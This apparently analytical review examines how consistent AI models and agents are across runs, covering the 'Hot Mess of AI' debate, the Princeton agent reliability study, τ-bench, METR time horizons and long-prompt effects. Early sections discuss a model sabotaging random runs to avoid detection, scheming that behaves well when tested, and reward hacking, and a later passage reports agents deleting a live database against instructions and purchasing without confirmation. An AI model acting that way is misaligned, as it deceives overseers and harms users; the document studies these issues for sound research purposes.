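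RobertM mainly objects that this conclusion relies on two meanings of "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't pursue a goal effectively. Under the paper's definition, a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million is almost completely incoherent even though it hardly ever fails, while a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent.

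Someone on the authors' side replied below RobertM's critique, agreeing that the word had caused confusion and suggesting the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". The reply also listed two other kinds of coherence that the study hadn't measured: how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single run are related. Hägele and colleagues then revised the blog post, which now uses "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, also uses the new term but keeps the forecast of industrial accidents.

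Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the original blog post, parts of which he called sloppy, but defended the paper. He accepts that a broken model can be coherent under the definition. He also thinks the nearly perfect but "incoherent" model would be better to have, because any goal it pursued that it wasn't trained for would vary across copies of the model and over time.

High variance can come from a deliberate policy as well as from unrelated mistakes. If a model sabotaged one run in ten, chosen at random to avoid detection, and succeeded on the rest, its error-incoherence would be 0.9. It would count as a hot mess by this measure, even though all its failures served the same goal.

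The two also disagree about scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. RobertM says the paper basically assumes that this won't happen. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a schemer fits the framework well, because it consistently brings about an outcome that nobody else wanted, which counts as bias. This is right if the schemer acts on its aims during the test. But if it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, its scheming would add no error, and the ratio would reflect only its unintended mistakes.

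Bias on these tests is also a doubtful measure of whether a model has a wrong goal. A model that picks the same wrong option on a chemistry question in every run probably has a fixed misconception about chemistry. So even if bias fell sharply as models grew, that would mostly show that larger models know more.

Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that only a tiny fraction of the ways a complex system can change over time steadily optimize one fixed goal, so one shouldn't expect an AI to behave this way without considerable effort. RobertM responds that systems that write grammatical English are also very rare among possible systems, yet training produces them, and that AI companies are making considerable efforts to build systems that pursue long tasks reliably.

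Sohl-Dickstein agrees with the first point and says it is why developers have to work for every such property. On the second, he argues that companies are trying to reduce total error and make no meaningful effort to control how it divides into bias and variance. That seems fair, but it leaves the theoretical argument weak, because if every useful property is rare, we can't tell from rarity alone whether a model will first learn the right goal or the ability to pursue one.

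Another objection is that the measure lumps together failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it received thousands of tokens earlier. It may act without looking up something it needed to know, or weigh two conflicting rules differently from one run to the next. All of these can appear as variance, but they need different remedies. Hägele and colleagues did not test whether failures disappeared when the instruction was repeated just before the critical decision, or when the agent was offered a chance to ask for more information. Those tests could have told some of the causes apart.

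Their forecast also depends on what the developers train for. They divide bias into two parts: how far the model departs, on average, from its training objective, and how far that objective departs from what people wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tests, which had clear right answers. If the objective is wrong, they expect the second part to dominate as models become more capable and the other errors shrink. They therefore recommend more attention to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by doing something its developers didn't intend. Such failures could become more consistent as models grow, and these experiments couldn't have detected that.

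## Are more capable agents more dependable from run to run?

More capable agents succeed on every run of many more tasks than older agents did. The number of tasks on which the result depends on luck has fallen much less. Weak agents can look almost as consistent as strong ones, mostly because they fail the same tasks every time.

### Why small error rates matter more for agents

An agent takes many actions to complete a task, and one wrong action can spoil the result. If each of $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $q$, and any failed step makes the task fail, the task succeeds with probability $q^n$. Under these assumptions, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%.

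The same arithmetic affects consistency. On a 500-step task, an agent with 99% success per step finishes less than 1% of the time. It nearly always fails, so its outcome consistency is 0.97. At 99.9% success per step, it finishes 61% of the time, but its outcome consistency falls to 0.05. The improved agent makes a tenth as many mistakes per step, but the outcome of any single run is much harder to predict.

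Real agents don't follow this formula exactly. They can notice a failed step and try again, which makes the formula too pessimistic, but an early mistake can also lead to later ones.

Some actions are also hard to undo. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite being told not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

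### Succeeding every time on τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all k attempts, to measure this kind of dependability. In the test, a language model plays a customer with a request, such as changing a flight. The agent talks to the customer, looks up and edits records, and has to follow the company's policy. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. Even agents built on GPT-4o succeeded on less than half of the tasks, and pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. An agent that always succeeded on the same half of the tasks would have a pass^8 of 50%, while one with a 50% chance of success on every attempt would have a pass^8 of about 0.4%.

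Some of this variation comes from the simulated customer. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) points out that the customer's messages also vary between runs, so pass^k on τ-bench measures the agent and the customer together. This test is realistic but harder than repeating an identical prompt. The successor, τ²-bench, adds technical-support tasks in which the customer can also use tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025), which gives the customer more ways to change the course of a run.

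Errors in the answer key have the opposite effect. Later work found such errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. A good agent will fail a task with a wrong answer key every time, so such tasks lower its accuracy but make it look more consistent. This may be why removing these tasks raised accuracy a lot in the Princeton study without reliably improving consistency.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On GAIA, the agents could browse the web, run code and handle files. The researchers repeated and reworded the tasks, made some tool calls fail, changed data formats, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result. The overall reliability score averages an agent's scores for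 consistency, robustness and predictability (how well its stated confidence matches its results).

They conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. They also report that outcome consistency is low in all the models, and that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Their explanation is that larger models know more ways to do a task, so their runs differ more.

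How small the gains in overall reliability look depends on how they are measured. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's results site, the least reliable agent scores 0.69 overall with 17% accuracy, and the most reliable scores 0.87 with 75% accuracy. Reliability looks almost flat next to that rise in accuracy, but its shortfall from a perfect score falls by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13, while the failure rate falls from 83% to 25%. By that measure, reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the difference is much smaller.

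The tracker's scores for outcome consistency follow the pattern one would expect from accuracy alone, with the highest values at the two ends. Grouping the 15 agents by accuracy, and calculating kappa from the published scores to correct for it, gives:

| Agents | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four most accurate | 75–80% | 0.81–0.87 | 0.71–0.80 |
| Eight in the middle | 44–71% | 0.55–0.73 | 0.55–0.73 |
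| Three least accurate | 17–28% | 0.69–0.80 | 0.61–0.64 |

The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 of an agent that is right 79% of the time. Kappa separates the stronger agents from the weaker ones better than outcome consistency does. The four most accurate agents are somewhat more consistent than the weaker agents' results would predict for their accuracy, so more capable agents do seem to be modestly more consistent.

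An outcome consistency of 0.85 means that two runs of the same task end differently about one time in ten, after allowing for the small number of runs. That might be fine for a research assistant, but at an airline, about one in ten pairs of customers with the same request would get different treatment.

### How much of the consistency is consistent failure?

The tracker's pages on three of the agents make it possible to count. They cover Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on the 26 airline tasks. The published scores for these agents fit exactly three runs per task, although the paper describes five. With three runs, the accuracy gives the total number of successes, and the outcome consistency gives the number of tasks with mixed results. That leaves only two or three ways to divide up the remaining tasks:

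| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Tasks right on every run | 1–3 | 12–13 | 18–19 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks wrong on every run | 16–18 | 7–8 | 2–3 |

Claude 3 Haiku gave the same result every time on 19 of the 26 tasks, and at least 16 of those were failures. GPT-5.5 did so on 21 tasks, and at least 18 were successes. Their consistency scores differ by only 0.07, which is far too small a difference to be statistically reliable with so few tasks, but a customer would find Claude 3 Haiku mostly useless and GPT-5.5 mostly dependable.

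The comparison is unusually fair because accuracies of 20.5% and 79.5% are equally far from 50% and so affect outcome consistency equally. GPT-5.5 solves at least 15 more tasks on every run than Claude 3 Haiku, but the number of tasks whose outcome depends on luck has fallen only from seven to five.

These figures roughly extend the pass^k results from 2024. On this subset, pass^3 is 4–12% for Claude 3 Haiku, 46–50% for GPT-5.2 and 69–73% for GPT-5.5. These results aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's pass^8 in retail, because the tasks are different and three successes in a row are easier than eight.

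Older results from GAIA show the same thing. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, an agent with 20% accuracy got the same result on every run for 72% of the tasks, and an agent with 71.5% accuracy did so for 70%. With 20% accuracy, the weaker agent can have succeeded on every run for at most 20% of the tasks, so it must have failed on every run for at least 52%. Rabanser and colleagues say consistent failure likely explains why some models are steadier on GAIA's harder levels, but they don't apply this explanation to small models.

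The study's explanation, that larger models have more ways to do a task, is still possible. But if that were the main cause, GPT-5.5's actions should vary more from run to run than Claude 3 Haiku's, and they vary less. The group of small models also makes it hard to isolate the effect of size, because it includes both the oldest model in the study, Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

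### The mistake in the earlier scores

The blog post *New Paper*, in which Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan presented an earlier version of the study, gives outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%. People still quote these figures, but they come from the faulty calculation that four readers spotted.

The original formula divided the variation between the runs of a task by the largest variation possible at that task's success rate, then subtracted this ratio from 1 to get the score. When an agent can only pass or fail a task, the success rate completely determines the variation, so the actual and largest possible variations are always equal. The researchers had also divided by $K-1$ instead of $K$ when calculating the variation, which raised the ratio from 1 to 1.25 for five runs. This made the score negative, and the software replaced it with 0. A task on which the agent succeeded four times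 out of five therefore got the same score as one on which it succeeded twice.

Comparing every task with the same maximum, 0.25, fixed the measure. Four successes out of five now score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. The tracker lists the choice of divisor as the cause of the error, but changing only the divisor would have made the ratio exactly 1, and every task with mixed results would still have scored 0.

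The old scores are still informative if read as the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed. In Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, this share ranged from 31% to 77% across 13 agents. It was 42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 54% for GPT-5.2 with its extra-high reasoning setting. So even an agent that reasoned at length got mixed results across runs on nearly half the tasks.

The final version also closed three leaks in the GAIA tests. The correct answer was in a file the agent could open, some folder names revealed the benchmark, and some agents went straight to websites that host the answers. An agent that looks up the answer will probably be right every time, so the leaks could have inflated consistency as well as accuracy. After the fixes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable overall.

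### Steadier in what they do than in what order

All 15 agents were more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for types and 0.82 for order, while Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.76 and 0.61. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and see it as a weakness in planning.

The score for order also falls when runs differ in length, which makes that interpretation less certain. Suppose an agent looks up a record and edits it on one run, then does the same pair of actions twice on the next. Both runs have the same proportion of each action, so the score for types is perfect, but the score for order is only 0.5. An agent that sometimes double-checks its work would show the same gap as one that plans badly. Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee a consistent order. The most accurate agent on the tracker,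 at 80%, has one of the three lowest scores for order, 0.63.

The amount of work an agent does also varies from run to run, especially on open-ended tasks. In the earlier results, an agent's use of resources typically varied by 16–26% of its average on the airline tasks and by 37–62% on GAIA. Gemini models and many of the Claude models took far more actions on GAIA's harder levels. A company that pays per action would therefore find its bills hardest to predict on the tasks where it most needs a capable agent.

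Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that setting the temperature to zero may also make the agents look steadier than they are in ordinary use. The comparison is unfair to the reasoning models if their default settings involve random sampling. Those models were generally more reliable than the others but not clearly more consistent on τ-bench.

### Rewording, faults and confidence

The newest models handle reworded instructions somewhat better than older ones, but accuracy doesn't predict this ability well. The four most accurate agents on the tracker score 0.84 to 0.90 on prompt robustness, and the three least accurate score 0.83 to 0.91. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku both scored a perfect 1.00, though Claude 3 Haiku's score means only that rewording didn't lower its already poor accuracy.

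Rewording did more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading matters little, while the same misreading may lead an agent on the open web to start a completely different search. This seems plausible, but the paraphrases are another possible cause. GPT-4o wrote them to imitate casual typing, with abbreviations and small errors. In the paper's example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one rewrite names France and Paris, which does part of the agent's work. Other rewrites would make the task harder if they left something out.

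Most agents score close to 1 when tools fail, and the paper takes this to mean that they cope well with technical faults. However, the test was mild. The software triggered a fault on 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode, it then retried each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail about 10% of the time, so the agent saw a fault on only about 2% of its calls. These near-perfect scores count towards the overall reliability score and leave it less room to rise.

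The largest improvement was in calibration, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. On the airline tasks, the calibration score was 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.73 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 for GPT-5.5. But an agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would have scored 0.31, 0.70 and 0.90 at those models' respective levels of accuracy. Calibration may therefore have improved across these three agents only because their accuracy rose to match confidence that was already high.

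Confidence is more useful if it is higher on the tasks an agent gets right than on those it gets wrong. The study measures this with a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.41, GPT-5.2 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72. Reporting the same confidence on every task could not produce this improvement, so a user of GPT-5.5 could benefit somewhat from rechecking the tasks it was least sure of. On GAIA, however, this ability has not clearly improved and has worsened in some of the newest models.

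### Will enough capability solve the problem?

Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a perfect agent would need no separate test of consistency by comparing consistency to fairness. A classifier that never makes a mistake treats all groups equally, but we can infer little from this about the classifiers people actually have.

Accuracy close to 100% forces an agent to be fairly consistent. With accuracy $P$ and $k$ runs per task, the share of tasks with at least one failure can't exceed $k(1-P)$. Over five runs, an agent with 99% accuracy can therefore have mixed results on at most 5% of tasks, but one with 80% accuracy could have them on every task. The strongest agents in the study are around 80%, so their accuracy doesn't yet force them to be consistent.

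In their blog post, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent working alone where mistakes have serious consequences would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before consistency stopped mattering. They acknowledge that a straight-line extension of the current trend would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't expect that to happen because they think going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

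The airline results favour the objection more than their reply suggests, though. Someone who needs success on every run could rely on Claude 3 Haiku for three tasks at most and on GPT-5.5 for at least 18. We can't tell whether OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 specifically to be consistent. But choosing a more capable agent is clearly a good way to get consistent success, even if it isn't enough on its own.

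### The gap between 50% and 80% success

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of task an agent can handle, defined as the time a skilled person needs for it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, almost 11 times its 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Both estimates used the original version of a task suite that METR has since revised.

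Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model for such data. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human working time. His reasoning, in the version of the paper that Forethought published, is that a task is a series of steps, each of which could end the attempt. Success then declines like the amount of a radioactive substance. With a 50% horizon of $h$, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

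$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}.$$

Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives $t = 0.32\,h$, so the 50% horizon $h$ should always be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon would then be 93 minutes.

Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second parameter, $k$:

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

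If $k$ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if it is below 1, the rate falls with the length of the task. Hamilton found values significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. For a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the versions compare as follows:

| | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate ($k=1$) | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Falling failure rate ($k=0.6$) | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
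| METR's estimate | 27 minutes | |

The newer model comes closer to METR's estimate. A $k$ of about 0.48 would match it, but Hamilton's estimate of $k$ for Claude Opus 4.5 was similar to the values for other agents. Ord says he is puzzled by this and suspects noise, since there is little data on any one model. The 99% horizon is even less certain. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and predicts 99% horizons about 20 times as long.

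Since $k$ has barely changed as models have improved, the 80% and 99% horizons should have grown in proportion to the 50% horizon. Newer agents are therefore more likely to succeed at a task of any given length. But raising an agent's success rate from 80% to 99% still requires shortening the task by about the same factor as it did for older agents.

METR's two horizons don't directly measure consistency, because they mix differences between tasks with variation between runs. An 80% success rate on 27-minute tasks could mean that Claude Opus 4.5 always completes 80% of the tasks and never completes the rest, or that it completes each task in 80% of runs. Both horizons would be the same in either case.

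Differences between tasks could explain why the failure rate seems to fall. If the rate were constant within each task, but the agent had a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 100 hours on the others, its 50% horizon would be 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon 44 minutes, nearly the same as with a $k$ of 0.6. The long tasks it completed would mostly come from the easier half. A low $k$ therefore needn't mean an agent becomes more dependable as it works through a task.

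Repeated runs of one very long task avoid this problem. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a complete attack on a simulated computer network. One frontier model finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). The results also became no easier to predict. Two randomly chosen runs had the same outcome 53% of the time with the earlier version and 47% of the time with the later one. The later version is still more worrying for a defender, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once.

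## Does a longer prompt make answers steadier?

Adding worked examples to a prompt usually makes answers steadier. Adding irrelevant text lowers accuracy, which probably makes answers vary more from run to run, but few researchers have checked this by repeating prompts at several lengths.

The claim that more context helps can mean either that a model built with a larger context window gives steadier answers, even to a short prompt, or that putting more text in the prompt steadies any model's answers.

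### Does a larger window help by itself?

No study seems to have isolated the effect of context window size on consistency. A fair test would run the same prompts several times on two versions of a model that differ only in window size. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of Llama-2, with windows of 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens, but only on accuracy. The two versions with larger windows also had extra training on long texts. The 80,000-token version was more accurate than the 4,000-token one on all six tasks, probably because it had room for more worked examples, but slightly less accurate than the 32,000-token version on two of them.

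Another approach is to limit how much text an agent can hold. *ReFold* (2026), a paper on compressing an agent's history, describes seven agent set-ups with limits of 16,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each set-up attempted the same 50 tasks twice at temperature zero. For the method labelled "compact", the two attempts had different outcomes on 7 tasks with a 16,000-token limit and on 5 with a 64,000-token limit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the basic agent, with a 256,000-token limit, the outcomes differed on 8 tasks.

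A tight token limit may make answers less steady, though. The method labelled "mask" ran closest to its limit of 16,000 tokens, and its two runs had different outcomes on 18 of the 50 tasks. It solved 17 tasks in one run and 25 in the other. A success rate near 50% would explain some of this variation but not all of it, because the published counts give "mask" a kappa of only about 0.26, compared with 0.56 to 0.73 for the other six methods.

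### Worked examples steady the form of an answer

A worked example is a solved question that comes before the real one in the prompt. Chatterjee and colleagues, who devised the POSIX index of prompt sensitivity, added up to three examples to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and tested four models with 7 billion parameters. These are the index values for changes of template, where a lower value means less sensitivity:

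| Model | No examples | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 1.12 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Llama-2 7B chat | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.22 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1.46 | 1.39 | 1.13 | 1.10 |

Adding a single example to the prompt also reduced sensitivity to rewording and spelling errors in all four models. For Llama-2 7B, the sensitivity index for rewording fell from 0.16 to 0.035. Second and third examples usually had little further effect.

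Some of this benefit probably comes from the format of the reply rather than the choice of option. The models wrote five tokens per question, but the letter of the chosen option takes only one, so much of the index may reflect the other four. An example shows what a reply should look like, which makes those four tokens easier to predict. A model could therefore score as less sensitive without choosing the same option much more often.

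### With hundreds of examples, their order matters less

Adding examples also adds another source of variation, because someone has to choose and order them. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, showed that with only a handful of examples, changing the order could move accuracy from nearly the best of the time to the level of random guessing. This happened at every model size they tested, and an order that worked well for one model didn't carry over to another. *Order Matters* (2025), which compares the effects of choosing and ordering examples, reports that it is still hard to identify orders that work well everywhere.

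Bertsch and colleagues tested prompts with far more examples, up to about 2,000. In one task, Banking-77, the model assigns a bank customer's question to one of 77 categories. They shuffled the examples and counted how many answers changed. On every classification task, shuffling changed less than half as many answers with 1,000 examples as with ten. The software allowed only valid category names as answers, so badly formatted replies can't explain this result.

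The choice of examples also mattered less when there were more of them. On Banking-77, using examples that resembled the question instead of random ones raised accuracy by 51.5 points with one example but by only 4.9 points with 1,500.

Adding examples makes answers both more accurate and steadier, and the higher accuracy accounts for some of the added stability. Ten examples can cover at most ten of the 77 categories, so at least 67 have no example to show what belongs in them, whereas 1,000 examples give an average of 13 per category. For the version of Llama-2 with the largest context window, accuracy on the classification tasks rose by an average of 36.8 points between ten and 1,000 examples. The more often a model is right, the less often its answers can change.

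The order of examples can still lower accuracy if it follows a pattern. When Bertsch and colleagues sorted 1,169 examples by category, accuracy on a task with 151 categories fell by 25.7 points. Sorting made little difference when there were few examples, because most categories then had one example or none.

Another experiment by Bertsch and colleagues suggests why a random order is mostly harmless. They changed the model so that each example could draw only on examples near it, while the final question could still draw on all of them. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples were enough to recover 95% of the normal accuracy. They infer that the model mostly looks up examples relevant to the question, wherever they are, instead of building a general rule from the whole series. Each example does seem to need neighbours from other categories, which sorting by category removes.

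The models in these experiments were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Bertsch and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples, but they ran each test only once, so the results can't show how much the order of examples affects larger models' answers. As the number of examples grew, accuracy levelled off fairly early, while the models kept producing fewer invalid category names.

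### Long prompts lower accuracy

The evidence against long prompts is mostly about average accuracy, not individual answers. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and moved that document around. Average accuracy was often highest when it came first or last, and much lower when it was in the middle. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), none of the models did equally well at every position, either on this task or when looking up an entry in a long list. This is a kind of prompt sensitivity, because moving a document doesn't change what it says.

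Newer models seem less sensitive to where information sits in a long prompt. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, on finding one sentence in a long text, using eight text lengths and eleven positions for the sentence. Position made no notable difference, but accuracy still fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question was less similar in meaning to the sentence.

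Chroma found that average accuracy falls as prompts get longer. Its report calls this performance "increasingly unreliable", but it describes no repeated runs, and most of the models ran at temperature zero, so the finding doesn't show whether answers to the same prompt vary more. Chroma also works on retrieval, the selection of short relevant passages for a model to use, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work badly.

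In a separate test, the models had to copy a sequence that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with a different word somewhere in it. They placed the different word correctly most often when it came early, and some wrote text unrelated to the input. But the reply had to be as long as the input, so this test can't separate the effect of a long prompt from that of a long answer.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do worse on longer prompts only because they can't find the relevant facts. They put the facts at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the facts and the question word for word for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%.

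Accuracy also fell when Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces. They then blocked two small models from using the filler, so that it only increased the distance between the facts and the question. With 30,000 tokens of filler, accuracy still fell by 8 to 50 points, depending on the model and the task. They link this to earlier work that attributes the problem to training, in which models get uneven practice with different positions in a text.

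Three commercial models mostly lost less accuracy when blank spaces were added. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points, and Gemini 2.0 improved on GSM8K. A Claude model, however, fell from 82% to 15% on MMLU, which is worse than guessing, so it probably often failed to choose an option. The published results for Claude are identical on two different tasks at every length, which looks like a copying error. All these experiments measured accuracy, not variation between runs.

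### What lower accuracy does to repeated runs

As accuracy $P$ falls from near 100% towards 50%, repeated runs have more room to disagree, whatever the cause of the fall. With kappa at its reference value of 0.5, two runs have different outcomes on a share of the questions equal to

$$P(1-P).$$

This is 2% at 98% accuracy and 25% at 50%, and it falls again below that.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, provides accuracy figures for a realistic use of long prompts. Roig generated documents from a database, so that every question had a known answer, and tested 35 open models. Of the 26 that Roig tested with both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 25 were less accurate with the longer prompt, and the median fall was 10.4 points. The first figure in each cell below is accuracy, and the second is how often two runs would differ if kappa were 0.5:

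| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94% / 6% | 88% / 11% | 83% / 14% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93% / 6% | 86% / 12% | 38% / 23% |
| Qwen3 4B | 79% / 16% | 60% / 24% | 52% / 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43% / 24% | 31% / 21% | not tested |

By this estimate, the first three models become less consistent as the prompt grows, while Llama 3.2 3B becomes more consistent because it fails more often.

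The real disagreement rates could be higher if long prompts make a model erratic, or lower if they lead it to fail on the same questions every time. GLM 4.6 may fail consistently. With 200,000-token prompts, it invented answers to 72% of the questions about things that weren't in the documents, up from 7% at 32,000 tokens. The invented answers may differ from run to run, but they all count as wrong. Roig ran each setting eight times and released the raw outputs, so anyone could calculate the disagreement at each length.

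In these tests, the task can get harder as the prompt gets longer. Some questions require the model to combine facts from many documents, and these questions get harder as the number of documents grows.

Larger models did not consistently keep their accuracy better as prompts grew longer. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 54% to 44% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 70% to 42% for the 70-billion-parameter version, and from 85% to 58% for the 405-billion-parameter version. At 128,000 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model was no longer more accurate than the smallest. Among the Qwen3 models, the largest general-purpose model (235 billion parameters) was still 18 points ahead of the 4-billion-parameter model at 200,000 tokens.

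### Repeated runs at several lengths

The most direct evidence on variation comes from *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026), in which four models summarized the history of a long session, as many agents do when their context window is nearly full. The researchers ran each request ten times with random sampling, using inputs of roughly 4,000 to 96,000 tokens.

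The table gives the spread in summary length, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and the average similarity in meaning between summaries, which is 1 if they all mean the same:

| Model | Spread, 4,000 tokens | Spread, 96,000 | Similarity, 4,000 | Similarity, 96,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 25% | 43% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20% | 69% | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 85% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
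| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 172% | 0.73 | 0.49 |

All four models were less consistent on both measures with the longest input than with the shortest, though consistency didn't fall steadily in between. The 172% spread for Llama 3.3 70B may come from a single run. One summary about 13 times as long as each of the other nine would produce it, and with a 64,000-token input the spread was only 26%.

A model that gets stuck repeating itself could produce such a summary. Roig found that this was rare with prompts of 32,000 tokens but became a serious problem for some models at 128,000 or more. It was also more common at temperature zero, with rates up to 48 times as high as at temperature 1. Setting the temperature to zero to get repeatable answers can therefore make a model more likely to get stuck on a long prompt.

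Summarizing becomes a more open task as the input grows, so the summaries don't show that the answer to a fixed question becomes less steady with a longer prompt. On average, a summary was 26% as long as a 4,000-token input but 3% as long as a 96,000-token one. A model that must cut a text to 3% of its length has many more reasonable choices about what to keep. The variation still matters for agents, since an agent that keeps different facts on each run may act differently later.

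Cim and colleagues also tested a larger and a smaller model from each family at the same prompt lengths. The larger model's summaries were more similar to each other in 10 of 12 comparisons, but this advantage had almost disappeared by 96,000 tokens. Its summaries varied less in length in only 5 of the 12. All four models have a 128,000-token context window, so the size of the window can't explain the differences between them.

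Two other papers report how much the total score varied across repeated runs of a whole test. *LongR* (2026) reports three runs of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on LongBench v2, a test with long documents. The standard deviation was 0.9 points on short items, 1.2 on medium items and 1.0 on long items. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports five runs of Qwen3 1.7B, with standard deviations of about 0.3 points on three long-context tests, 0.5 on GSM8K and 2.0 on GPQA.

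These figures are weak evidence that prompt length has no effect or even helps. The short and long items are different questions, and scores vary less on tests with more questions. Changes in individual answers can also cancel out in the total score. A better test would pad the same questions to several lengths, as Du and colleagues did, and run each version many times.

### Which added text steadies answers?

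Passages that resemble the right answer are among the most likely to make a model's answers less consistent. Chroma hid a sentence about the best writing advice from a college classmate in a text, then added similar sentences, such as one about a professor's advice. Adding one such sentence lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the effect grew with the length of the text. A second plausible answer takes probability away from the right one, so repeated runs should split between them more often. But some of the errors may be consistent, since two of the four added sentences appeared in wrong answers more often than the others.

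Irrelevant chat history also lowers accuracy. Chroma asked models 306 questions about chat histories, once with the full history (about 113,000 tokens) and once with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Models from all four families did better with the short version. Reasoning before answering raised scores on both versions but didn't close the gap. The Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they often declined to answer from the full history. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat didn't contain two dates that were in it.

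If a prompt has to be long, the user can have the model copy out the relevant facts, then have it answer from only those facts in a new, short prompt. Du and colleagues tried this with Mistral 7B on GSM8K problems that contained about 26,000 tokens of filler. Accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% the model scored without filler. They didn't test whether the answers also became more repeatable. The copying step could vary between runs, and the method fails if the model misses a fact.

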